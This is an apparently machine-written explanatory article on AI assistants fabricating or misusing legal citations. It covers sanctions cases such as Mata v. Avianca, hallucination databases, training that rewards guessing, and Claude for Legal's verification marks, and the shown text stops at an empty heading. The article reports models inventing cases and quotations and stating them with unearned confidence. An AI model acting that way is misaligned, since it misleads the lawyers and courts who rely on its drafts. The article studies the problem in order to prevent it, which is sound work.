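# How an AI assistant should handle citations and other claims of authority in court filings, regulatory submissions and audit reports

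## What an authority claim is, and how AI drafts get it wrong

A court filing cites earlier decisions and statutes, a drug company's regulatory submission cites clinical trials, and an audit report cites accounting standards and the client's ledgers. Each citation is an authority claim, which is a statement that a named source exists and supports a point. The person who signs or submits the document, called the signer here, is responsible for every authority claim in it.

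Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have used AI assistants to help write court filings, regulatory submissions and audit reports. The assistants have sometimes supplied cases that no court ever decided, or real cases that hold something other than what the draft claims. Lawyers and journalists call both kinds of error hallucinations. By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches in Paris, had found 2,334 court cases involving such material, as Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). People disagree about what an assistant should do to prevent these errors, partly because they treat "a bad citation" as one kind of mistake when it is several.

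### Five parts that can fail

Take an invented example, from a brief for a tenant who faces eviction:

> "A landlord who accepts late rent for six months gives up the right to evict for lateness." *Orlin v. Pace*, 212 Example Reports 340, 345 (2009).

The numbers are, in order, the volume (212) in a fictional series of printed decisions, the page where the case begins, and the page with the quoted words, which lawyers call the pincite. The citation makes five claims, and any of them can be false even when others are true.

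| Part of the claim | How the example could fail | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | No court ever decided *Orlin v. Pace* | A search of a case database |
| Its details are right | The case is real, but page 340 of volume 212 holds a shipping dispute | The same search, if the reader compares name and number |
| The quotation is exact | The court wrote "may give up", not "gives up" | Finding the words in the opinion |
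| The source supports the point | The court used those words to describe the tenant's argument, then rejected it | Reading the opinion |
| It is still good law | A higher court overruled *Orlin* in 2016 | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case |

Real filings contain all of these. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) lists types of failure found in US court records. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a database number that belongs to a different case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*. A plaintiff in Colorado attributed a quotation to the Supreme Court's *Chambers v. NASCO* that does not appear in the decision. Another lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about what a defamation plaintiff must prove, but the opinion contains nothing about that rule. The list has a separate category for wrong pincites but none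 for overruled cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a recent test in which even the strongest models sometimes made that error too, relying on decisions that a court had set aside.

An invented authority is a source, quotation or passage that does not exist, including a made-up quotation from a real case. An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not support the writer's point. The two require different checks. An existence check establishes whether the source is real, and software does this well. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, runs a service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags the ones it cannot match. A support check establishes whether the source backs the point. Hicks, writing for the same non-profit, says that its lookup tool does not do this and that somebody still has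 to read the case.

A quick look may not reveal that a citation is unsupported. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* says that typically the case exists, it passes a search in a commercial citator, and a skim may confirm that it concerns a related area of law.

This scheme also applies outside case law. A cited scientific study can be fictitious, carry the wrong year, or report a narrower result than the sentence citing it claims, and a technical standard can be replaced by a newer edition. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 non-existent references in 2025 alone. Consultancies, including KPMG, have had the same problem, according to Hale (2026) in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*.

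### Why the forum matters

An adversarial forum is a setting, such as a court or a contested proceeding before a regulator, where someone has both a reason and an opportunity to attack what a document says. An ordinary office memo usually has no such reader. The colleague who receives it wants it to be right, can ask the writer where a case came from, and may lose only an hour if the case turns out to be false. In litigation, the first person to read a citation closely may be the other side's lawyer, who is paid to find mistakes.

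In *Flycatcher v. Affable*, a trademark dispute in New York, opposing counsel told the court about 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations, as NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts. Opponents have learned that they can ask for the cost of the time they spend exposing such errors. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their false citations.

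Unchecked citations also create work for the court. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, found that five cases cited in a plaintiff's motion did not exist. He complained that he then had to survey the law on lawyers' misuse of AI instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". A filer who doesn't check a citation leaves that work to opposing counsel, law clerks and judges, and Liu and colleagues cite several decisions in which courts say these people are badly placed to do it.

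A client can lose claims over bad citations. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case from December 2025 in Charlotin's database, the court struck the briefs, imposed a $15,500 penalty and dismissed claims with prejudice, which means that the party cannot bring them again. Many other entries from the same month end in a warning. Courts differ, and so do judges on the same court, so a signer cannot count on leniency. *Oozing Into the Courts*, from UIC Law Library, describes a brief full of erroneous and hallucinated citations filed in the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. The majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, but Judge Hamilton, dissenting, wanted sanctions and said the errors had made the court's work harder.

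### How a model comes to write a false citation

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next token.

Legal citations follow a rigid pattern of party names, volume, series, page, court and year, which appears so often in training data that a model can easily reproduce it. The names and numbers of a landmark case also recur, so the most likely continuation is usually the correct one. When a case is obscure, or no suitable case exists, the model can still fill in the pattern with two plausible surnames, a court that handles such disputes and a year in the right range, and the result looks just as good as a real citation.

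Models store a lot of real law. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave several models only a case's citation and asked them to pick the court's holding, its ruling on the legal point, from five candidates. The strongest were right about three times in four, compared with one in five for random guessing. A lawyer who tests an assistant on famous cases will therefore see it do well, and may then trust it on cases it doesn't remember.

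Liu and colleagues gave 92 prompts for drafting whole documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models, each the free default in its day, and checked more than 8,000 resulting citations against two legal databases. Around 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. OpenAI has since replaced all of these models, so the figures are weak evidence about today's best ones. They are also a lower bound on citation errors, because the researchers counted only non-existent cases and mismatched names, not real cases that fail to support the point. Newer models put more citations into each document and draw them from less famous cases, so a careful reader has more to check and each check takes longer. This trend is less likely than the false citations to go away as models improve.

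An assistant with retrieval uses the user's question to search a database, copies the passages it finds into the model's input, and has the model write its answer with those passages in view. The citation then has a known provenance, a record of whether it came from a source the assistant opened during the task, the user's own material, or the model's memory. A case the assistant has just pulled from a court database almost certainly exists.

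A retrieved source may still not support the sentence that cites it, because the search can return the wrong passage and the model can misstate the right one. In an evaluation that Demir cites, commercial legal research tools built on retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. He also describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

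Post-training also affects how a model handles citations. A model trained only to predict text will continue a document, but it does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so and to give the answers people prefer, typically by showing it worked examples and then rewarding the responses that human raters or automatic graders score highest. If a response that cites a case scores higher than one admitting that no case came to mind, the model learns to supply a case. Demir, drawing on work by Kalai and colleagues, argues that current training and testing do reward guessing in this way. Such training and testing discourage abstention, where the assistant says that it knows of no suitable authority or found none.

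### Mata v. Avianca

The case that made the problem famous was a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. The claimant's lawyers, at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, used ChatGPT to oppose a motion to dismiss because their research subscription gave them poor access to federal decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that their submission cited at least six decisions that do not exist, with fabricated quotations. When opposing counsel and the court challenged the cases, the lawyers stood by them and handed in what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

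On 22 June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. He faulted the lawyers for abandoning their duty under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to ensure that a filing is accurate, and for continuing to defend the fakes after court orders had questioned them. In a passage that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, he listed the harms: the opponent spends time and money exposing the deception, the court neglects other work, and the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported.

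In *Nash v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, an appeal court in Western Australia found similar fictitious authorities about six weeks before Castel did, though AI was only suspected there. But *Mata* is the case that other courts quote. Castel attached one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion under a watermark that warned against citing it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main US legal databases, then loaded its full text, with links to other fake cases, and took a few days to remove it, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). During that time, a check on whether *Varghese* existed might well have wrongly confirmed that it did.

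### How many cases, and who files them

Charlotin started his database in April 2025, when he was teaching the limits of language models in law and found little data on hallucinations. When Demir read it on 19 October 2026, it listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the total (42%), a party cited a real authority for something it does not support. This group overlaps with the others, since a single brief can contain both an invented case and a misused one. Even with that overlap, an assistant that never invented a case could still make many of the recorded errors. Fabricated citations are still the most common type, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations, in Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers incidents up to mid-December 2025.

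Charlotin counts decisions, which limits what anyone can infer from his total. He includes a matter when a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also uses his judgment to add some decisions where AI use remained an allegation. He leaves out mere accusations by one party, and he does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court. The count also omits errors that nobody noticed or that a judge did not mention. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easiest to get. Other people keep national lists. One barrister's list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by late October.

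The quarterly figures for 2026 are falling. Robert gives 462, 435 and 376 for the first three quarters and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and he does not regard hallucinations as a major problem for the courts. He may be right that the numbers are falling, but part of the fall is probably due to delays in adding decisions to the database. Bloomberg Government counted 712 decisions in the database at the end of December 2025, but Demir's figures from ten months later imply 939 from before 2026. More than 200 were therefore added late, and the figures for recent quarters will probably rise too. Courts may also be slower to notice unsupported citations than fictitious ones. If so, a shift from fictitious to unsupported citations would look like progress in these figures.

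The total is tiny compared with all litigation. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares an earlier US count with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and arrives at one documented hallucination for every 41,000 cases. But that rate is a poor guide to the risk in a brief that an opponent will read, because it includes only the errors that someone caught, and many of the 40 million cases will have ended without a contested brief.

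The best-known analysis of who files these documents is Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, from Stanford. Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind the 114 US cases in Charlotin's database that involved lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of 129 firms and government offices, half were solo practices and 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defence in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

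The 90% share for solo and small firms does not show that their lawyers are more careless than others. Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess a firm's size, and she says small and solo practices dominate the profession anyway. Large firms get caught too. According to AEI, Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge in 2026 for a filing with fabricated citations.

Her sample also leaves out the largest group, people who represented themselves. The same download contained 160 such US cases, 58% of the combined total, and by June 2026 UNC Law Library found a similar split, about 60% to 40%, across 1,058 US cases. These signers are the least able to run a support check. They have no subscription to a commercial legal database, and according to Liu and colleagues, many do not know that an AI system can make up a case.

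### Four views of what an assistant should do

One view is that an assistant should draft as well as it can and leave checking to the signer, who is responsible for the document. Another is that it should attach a verification flag to every authority it has not checked, to show that the claim still needs to be compared with its source. A stricter view, the source-first rule, is that an assistant may cite only what it has opened and read during the task. The most cautious view is that no document should be filed until a professional reviewer has gone through it.

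## The view that checking is the signer's job

On this view, an assistant asked for a brief should write the most persuasive one it can, using whatever citations seem to fit, with a general notice that its answers may contain mistakes. The lawyer then looks up every case before filing, as a partner is supposed to check a junior colleague's draft.

The argument for this view is that the signer has the training, tools and incentive to check. A litigator knows how to read cases and usually subscribes to a database with a citator. She has to read the important decisions anyway, because a judge may ask about them at the hearing. She can lose money, clients or her licence over a false citation, whereas a court cannot fine a language model. A flawed draft is still useful to her, because she can use a wrong citation attached to a sound argument to work out what to search for. An assistant that wrote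 only what it could back up might leave out the argument along with the case.

Supporters can add that the signer may check less if the assistant does some of the checking. Lawyers do become less careful with tools they trust. A Pennsylvania filing contained eight fake citations from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). A Connecticut lawyer in similar trouble complained that he had "trusted a tool", according to Law360's *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'* (2025). But this doesn't show that lawyers would check more if the assistant checked nothing. The tool Pfefferkorn most often found behind lawyers' bad filings was ChatGPT, a general chatbot rather than a legal research product.

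### What a signature certifies

In US federal courts the duty comes from Rule 11. Anyone who signs or files a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal contentions. *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Oklahoma, reminds filers that the rule also covers people without a lawyer.

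Sincerely believing that a fake case is real is no defence, because courts ask what a reasonable person would have done. In April 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania sanctioned a Mr Rajan for repeated misuse of AI. In the passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, the judge concluded that Rajan should have known his citations were wrong. When Rajan said he had been short of time, the judge answered that he could have requested an extension.

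A signer also cannot hand the duty to someone else. The Supreme Court called it "personal, nondelegable" in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment* (1989). A 1993 amendment made law firms ordinarily liable alongside their lawyers, but it did not relieve the signer of responsibility.

Lawyers also owe the court a duty of candour. Under Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court and must correct one already made. Because of the word "knowingly", this duty is narrower than Rule 11 at the time of filing, but it is more demanding afterwards because a lawyer who learns that a cited case is fake must tell the court. Reporting the error can also help the lawyer. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer who had himself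 reported that his use of AI had put multiple errors into a joint brief.

The Association's ethics committee applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024). It advised lawyers not to rely on AI output without independently verifying it to an appropriate degree, which depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to reread every contract it summarises. The committee gave no such latitude for citations in court papers, which lawyers must check. State bars have issued their own opinions, including Washington's advisory opinion 202505. It covers competent use of AI and candour to courts, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

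English law takes much the same view. In *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his own client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities were fictitious. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research, or who rely on somebody else's research, must check the results against authoritative sources. They also said that guidance alone was not enough, and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures. They thus went further than the pure form of this view, since they asked people other than the signer to prevent the error.

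### New rules on verifying citations

Courts and legislators have started to state the duty explicitly. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. This wording plainly requires filers to check that each authority exists. It is less clear whether a real case that does not support the point counts as "accurately cited".

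California's courts have used stricter language. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a state appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 and said that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified. In January 2026, the state Senate passed SB 574, which would put almost the same words into statute. The other side's lawyers in *Noland* had a reason to check but did not notice the fake citations either, so the court refused to award their client its legal fees.

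In Opinion 705 (February 2025), the Texas state bar's ethics committee told lawyers to verify AI output. In February 2026, in a case about a lawyer's fake citations, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, said it had considered a special rule for AI but concluded that its existing powers were enough to deter misconduct. Other judges act case by case. After one bad motion, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes, ordered the offending party to certify its use of generative AI, according to the American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

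All of these measures put the duty on the filer. On the legal question, then, the view is right.

### When several people sign

In a Kansas patent case, a duty that nobody can delegate fell on several lawyers at once. The plaintiff, Lexos, had six lawyers of record, and its July 2025 filings included a brief with citations that ChatGPT had made up. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed had broken Rule 11. It released one from further sanctions and punished the rest according to their part in the violations.

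Sandeep Seth, who took responsibility for the brief, was fined $5,000. He also lost his permission to appear in that court and had to report himself to his licensing bodies, according to *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (Law360, 2026). Two lawyers from another firm were fined $3,000 each, and one of them had to file a certificate describing the firm's internal procedures. *Judge Hits Lawyers With $12,000 In Sanctions For AI Errors* (Mealey's, 2026) reports total fines of $12,000 for four lawyers, which leaves $1,000 for the fourth.

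A federal magistrate judge in Delaware divided the blame differently. The court there requires lawyers from elsewhere to work with local counsel, a Delaware lawyer who files the papers. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers had violated professional conduct rules through a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

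Local counsel in a Philadelphia case also escaped a fine. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) ordered his New York colleague to pay $4,000. She had fired the new lawyer who used AI but did not explain why she had not read the cases herself. The local lawyer had promptly admitted his error and taken a course, so the judge only required him to send the ruling and his AI policy to a local bar association, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026).

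A magistrate judge in Oregon was much harsher in the *Couvrette* winery dispute, ordering the local lawyer to pay 15% of $94,704 in costs and fees, or about $14,200. The lawyer's failure to participate meaningfully had allowed a visiting lawyer to file more than 20 fake citations and quotations, according to *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (Mealey's, 2026).

The duty is the same for every signer, but the penalty for neglecting it varies greatly. The Kansas case is also the best support here for the worry about divided duties, because five lawyers signed and the fake citations still reached the court. Each may have assumed that a colleague had checked them, but under Rule 11 each signer owes the whole duty. If an assistant also checked citations, the signer's legal duty would not change, but she might pay less attention. The sanctions rulings can't settle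 whether she would, because that is a question about behaviour.

### Whether sanctions deter

If checking is the signer's job, penalties should make signers do it. Rule 11 limits a sanction to what will deter the offender and others in the same position. Yet recorded US cases rose from 37 in 2024 to 524 in 2025 and 668 in the first seven months of 2026, according to figures from Charlotin's database in Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026). Langham concludes that lawyers have not heeded the warnings.

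That inference is weaker than it looks, because AI use was rising as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 2% of them, or 200, contain a false citation. If sanctions halve the error rate while use grows to 50,000 briefs, there will be 500 bad briefs, more than twice as many, even though the sanctions worked. Judges and opponents have also become better at spotting fakes, which raises the recorded number, while better models lower it.

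Langham's figures don't support her view that judges are also losing patience. Courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 2025 cases (about 19%) and 58 of the 2026 cases (about 9%). Referrals to disciplinary bodies fell from 11% to 3%. Some 2026 cases were probably still awaiting a penalty when she counted. The share of litigants without lawyers hardly changed, so it can't explain the drop. About four in ten fines were between $1,000 and $5,000, the most common range, and some judges have been reducing them. Konnath (2026) reports in *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance* that in May 2026 an Indiana judge cut a recommended $7,500 sanction to $2,000, citing recent guidance from the Seventh Circuit. A lawyer who calculated the risk of being sanctioned might not be deterred by it.

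Some people reoffend after a court has dealt with them, as Rajan did. In Ohio, two lawyers promised a judge they would make sure all their future citations were accurate. Days later they submitted mediation statements that brought them back before him over possible misconduct, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio (2026). These cases show that sanctions fail with some people, but they don't show how many others started checking because they feared being sanctioned.

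To find that out, someone would have to compare error rates per AI-assisted filing across courts with tougher and milder penalties, and nobody has the data. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), points out that the federal judiciary has no central record of AI-related sanctions, although it must already publish figures on certain sanctions in bankruptcy cases. The article asserts that the courts' response has failed to deter, but then concedes, more soundly, that without data nobody can tell whether standing orders or larger penalties work.

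Deterrence also requires a signer who can check. People without lawyers often can't, and they account for 405 of Langham's 668 cases from 2026. Some lawyers can't either. The lawyer who filed the fake citations in *Flycatcher* told the court that he had dropped a research subscription because of its cost and could not verify some of his citations.

Even a well-prepared signer can fail. In a 2026 case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. According to Will's 2026 letter in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the wrong descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and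 did not penalize the firm.

### Whose assertion is it?

The signer's duty to the court doesn't settle what an assistant owes the signer. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks an assistant for a brief, and the draft includes the line citing *Orlin v. Pace*, the invented case from the earlier example. If she files it, she misleads the court. Whether the assistant has already misled her depends on whether the citation is the assistant's assertion or hers.

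Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a published document that describes how Claude should behave. Its honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, in which the speaker claims in the first person that something is true. A performative assertion is one that both sides know is not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. A persuasive essay written at a user's request is performative, so Claude does not lie by writing one it disagrees with. Anthropic expects to revise the document, but the copy on its website still had the January preface on 29 November 2026.

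A brief resembles a persuasive essay. The lawyer knows that the assistant takes the tenant's side because she asked it to, and one can argue that the citation is part of the same performance. The whole document is in her voice and addresses the court, so the assistant is only proposing words for her to adopt or strike out. She has also seen the notice that the assistant can make mistakes. Askell and colleagues add that causing harm directly is generally worse than facilitating harm that a third party freely causes, and a lawyer who files a brief without reading it does so freely.

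This argument fails because both sides must know when a statement is a performance. The lawyer knows that the brief is one-sided, but she doesn't know that *Orlin* is fictitious, and she wouldn't want it if she did. If she had asked for a mock brief for a television script, both sides would understand that the cases were invented. In a real brief, the assistant uses the citation to argue to the court, but also tells the lawyer that the decision exists and that she can rely on it. She has no reason to take that as a performance. The invented case therefore misleads her first, even if she catches it and it misleads no one else.

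Two other passages support the same conclusion. Askell and colleagues count misleading implicature (conveying a false impression without stating it) as a form of deception. They also hold Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what a user has requested. That higher standard applies to the fake case, which the assistant added on its own when the lawyer requested a brief.

Under the same document, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and not convey more confidence than it has. A full citation with volume and page conveys a great deal of confidence, so if the model has any internal sign that the case is doubtful, printing the citation without comment breaks that standard. This is true even if, as a defender can fairly argue, it may not be deception. The document defines deception as involving an attempt to create a false belief, and a model that completes a familiar pattern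 with a plausible name may not be attempting that.

The general notice does not solve this problem. It warns the lawyer that some citations may be false but doesn't identify which ones, so she has to check them all. The rules already require her to do that, and she can with a good database and enough time. A tenant who represents himself gets the same notice but may have no practical way to check the citations.

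## The view that an assistant should mark every authority it has not checked

Supporters of verification flags would replace the general notice with a warning on the citation itself. They would let the assistant draft the whole brief and include a case it knows only from training, as long as it marks the case as unchecked.

The main argument for marking unchecked authorities is that a half-remembered case can be a good lead. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks for a brief, and the assistant associates the name *Orlin* and a date around 2009 with the idea that a landlord who keeps accepting late rent loses the right to evict for it. The real case might be *Orland v. Pace*, from 2011. A finished citation would mislead her, and leaving the case out might lose her the argument. If the assistant includes what it remembers and marks it as unchecked, she has a name, a rough date and a legal idea to search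 for. She may find *Orland* in ten minutes, and if she finds nothing, she loses little by cutting the sentence.

It is hard to say how often such leads would be useful. In Demir's test, the strongest models usually picked the right holding, but Demir gave them the citation. A model drafting a brief also has to produce the citation, so it will probably be right less often.

A flag also fixes the honesty problem with an unmarked citation, because it cancels the confidence that a volume and page number convey.

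### How Claude for Legal marks citations

Anthropic built this approach into Claude for Legal, a set of 12 plugins that it announced on 12 May 2026 in *Claude per il settore legale* (2026). Each plugin is a bundle of written instructions for one kind of legal work, such as litigation or employment law. Anthropic also released more than 20 connectors, which link Claude to outside software and databases. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 20,000 legal professionals had signed up for Anthropic's latest legal webinar.

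Anthropic's *Litigation Counsel Plugin* describes how the marking works for litigators:

1. The lawyer connects a research tool. One choice is CourtListener, the Free Law Project's database of US court records. Through it, Claude can search opinions and check citations against a standard list, according to Anthropic's *CourtListener*.
2. She asks for a draft. When Claude finds an authority through a research connector, it puts the source's name beside the citation so that she can trace it.
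3. When Claude takes an authority from its training or from a web search, it adds [verify] or [verify-pinpoint].
4. If she has connected no research tool, Claude marks every citation [verify]. A note above the draft also records that it did not verify the sources.
5. She compares each marked citation with the primary source before anyone relies on it.

It is sensible to be as cautious about citations found through web search as about those recalled from memory, because a web page that mentions a case may have copied the citation from another chatbot.

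In the main documentation for the plugins, Anthropic tells users to connect a research tool before setting up anything else. The advice matters because of the fourth step. If every citation carries the same mark, the lawyer can't use the marks to decide which citations to check first, so they are no more useful to her than a general notice.

Naming a citation's source also doesn't show that the case supports the sentence. Anthropic obscures this when it describes research connectors as the difference between "a verified citation and a citation you have to check". A busy lawyer could conclude that citations with a named source don't need checking.

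Claude may also fail to add a mark. Anthropic's *CLAUDE.md*, a guide for people who work on the plugins, says that most of the work is editing prompts, not application code. Most of the plugins come with an empty file for hooks, which are small programs that run automatically before or after Claude acts. The marking therefore seems to depend mainly on Claude following written instructions. A lawyer can catch some omissions, because every citation should have either a source's name or a [verify] mark, so one with neither is suspicious. She would find it much harder to notice that Claude had put a source's name on a case it recalled from training.

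According to the introduction to another developer's modified copy of Anthropic's repository, the attorney remains responsible, and the plugins are meant to speed up her review.

### Different marks for different gaps

A bare [verify] doesn't show the signer what needs checking, so she may check the wrong thing. In *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, a federal case in New York, lead counsel looked up the cited cases in LexisNexis and confirmed that they were real and relevant. Nobody compared the quotations with the opinions word for word, according to the lawyers' explanation in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025). A lawyer who works that way would clear a [verify] mark as soon as she found the case, and an invented quotation would stay in the brief.

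Claude for Legal and an adaptation of it have more specific marks:

| Mark | What the draft lacks | What the signer does |
|---|---|---|
| [CITE: …] | An authority for a legal point | Supplies or confirms one |
| [FACT NEEDED: …] | A fact missing from the case notes | Finds it, or removes the section |
| [VERIFY: …] | Confirmation of a factual or legal statement | Checks it, or strikes it |
| [UNCERTAIN: …] | Confidence that the statement is right | Researches the point |
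| [SME VERIFY: …] | An expert's judgment, such as how strong an objection is | Asks a lawyer qualified in that area |
| [VERIFY: exact quote …] | Confirmation of the exact words | Compares them with the source |

The marks for missing facts and uncertain statements come from Anthropic's *draft*, a set of instructions for law school clinics, where students work on real cases under a professor. If an asylum application needs a client's date of entry and the notes don't have it, Claude should leave a marked gap and suggest where to look, such as the client's arrival record. It should never fill the gap with a plausible guess. The student then follows a checklist, which includes resolving every [VERIFY] mark through research or striking the passage.

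Agnostic Skills for Legal's *Brief Section Drafter*, an adaptation with no connection to Anthropic, tells the model to paraphrase, without quotation marks, until it has the source open. The developers say they copied this passage verbatim from the original plugins. The stated reason is that a nearly correct quotation is worse than a paraphrase, because it misrepresents the record and somebody will catch it. When the law points against an argument, the same instructions tell the model to say so and let the lawyer decide whether to press the argument, concede it or drop it.

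In the litigation plugin, Anthropic describes the marks as "action items", not disclaimers. A draft that still contains them is not final, however polished it looks. A lawyer can ignore a disclaimer and still have a finished document, but a brief with [FACT NEEDED] in its second sentence is visibly unfinished.

### One paragraph drafted three ways

Take a paragraph from the tenant's brief, in which all the names and cases are invented. The assistant opened *Dunmore* in a case database and recalled *Orlin* from training. It took the payment dates from the lawyer's notes, but she has no bank record for April. Without marks, the paragraph reads:

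> Ms Reyes paid her rent late from January to June, and the landlord kept every payment. A landlord who accepts late rent for six months "gives up the right to evict for lateness." *Orlin v. Pace*, 212 Example Reports 340, 345 (2009). The rule applies even if the lease says that accepting rent waives nothing. *Dunmore v. Vance*, 230 Example Reports 88, 91 (2014).

With marks in the text, it becomes:

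> Ms Reyes paid her rent late from January to June [FACT NEEDED: bank record for April], and the landlord kept every payment. A landlord who accepts late rent for six months gives up the right to evict for lateness. *Orlin v. Pace*, 212 Example Reports 340, 345 (2009) [VERIFY: from memory; case, page and rule not looked up]. The rule applies even if the lease says that accepting rent waives nothing. *Dunmore v. Vance*, 230 Example Reports 88, 91 (2014) [Example Database].

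The assistant has also dropped the quotation marks, because it has no opinion in front of it to quote from. In the remaining version, the paragraph stays clean and a table accompanies it:

| Check | Claim | Where it came from | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Orlin* states the six-month rule | The model's memory | Whether the case exists and what it held |
| 2 | Ms Reyes paid late in all six months | The lawyer's notes | The bank record for April |
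| 3 | *Dunmore* applies the rule despite the lease | Opinion opened in a database | Whether page 91 supports the sentence, and whether the case is still good law |

The unmarked paragraph shows the signer the argument but not where it came from. *Orlin*, which may not exist, looks as reliable as *Dunmore*, which does. She has to check all three claims from scratch, and if time is short, she has no reason to check *Orlin* first.

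With the marks in the text, she can see as she reads the sentence that its rule rests on a recalled case. She can't easily overlook them before filing, because a judge would see them too. But they make the paragraph's argument hard to follow, and each has room for only a few words. The source's name beside *Dunmore* also doesn't show that she still needs to run the case through a citator.

The table does give her that information. It also lists *Orlin* first because the rest of the argument depends on it. After the filing, she can add her results and keep the table as a record of what she did. A research checklist from the University of Wisconsin Law School recommends recording which sources the researcher verified and how, and which she did not and why. But if she pastes the paragraph into her brief without the table, she is working from the unmarked version again.

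Using both marks in the draft and a page of notes solves much of this. The template from Agnostic Skills for Legal puts marks in the draft and, in front of it, a page of notes that gives the number of marked record citations. If that number is seven but only five marked record citations remain in the draft, somebody has removed two marks, and the lawyer can ask whether anyone checked those citations.

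### When a mark disappears

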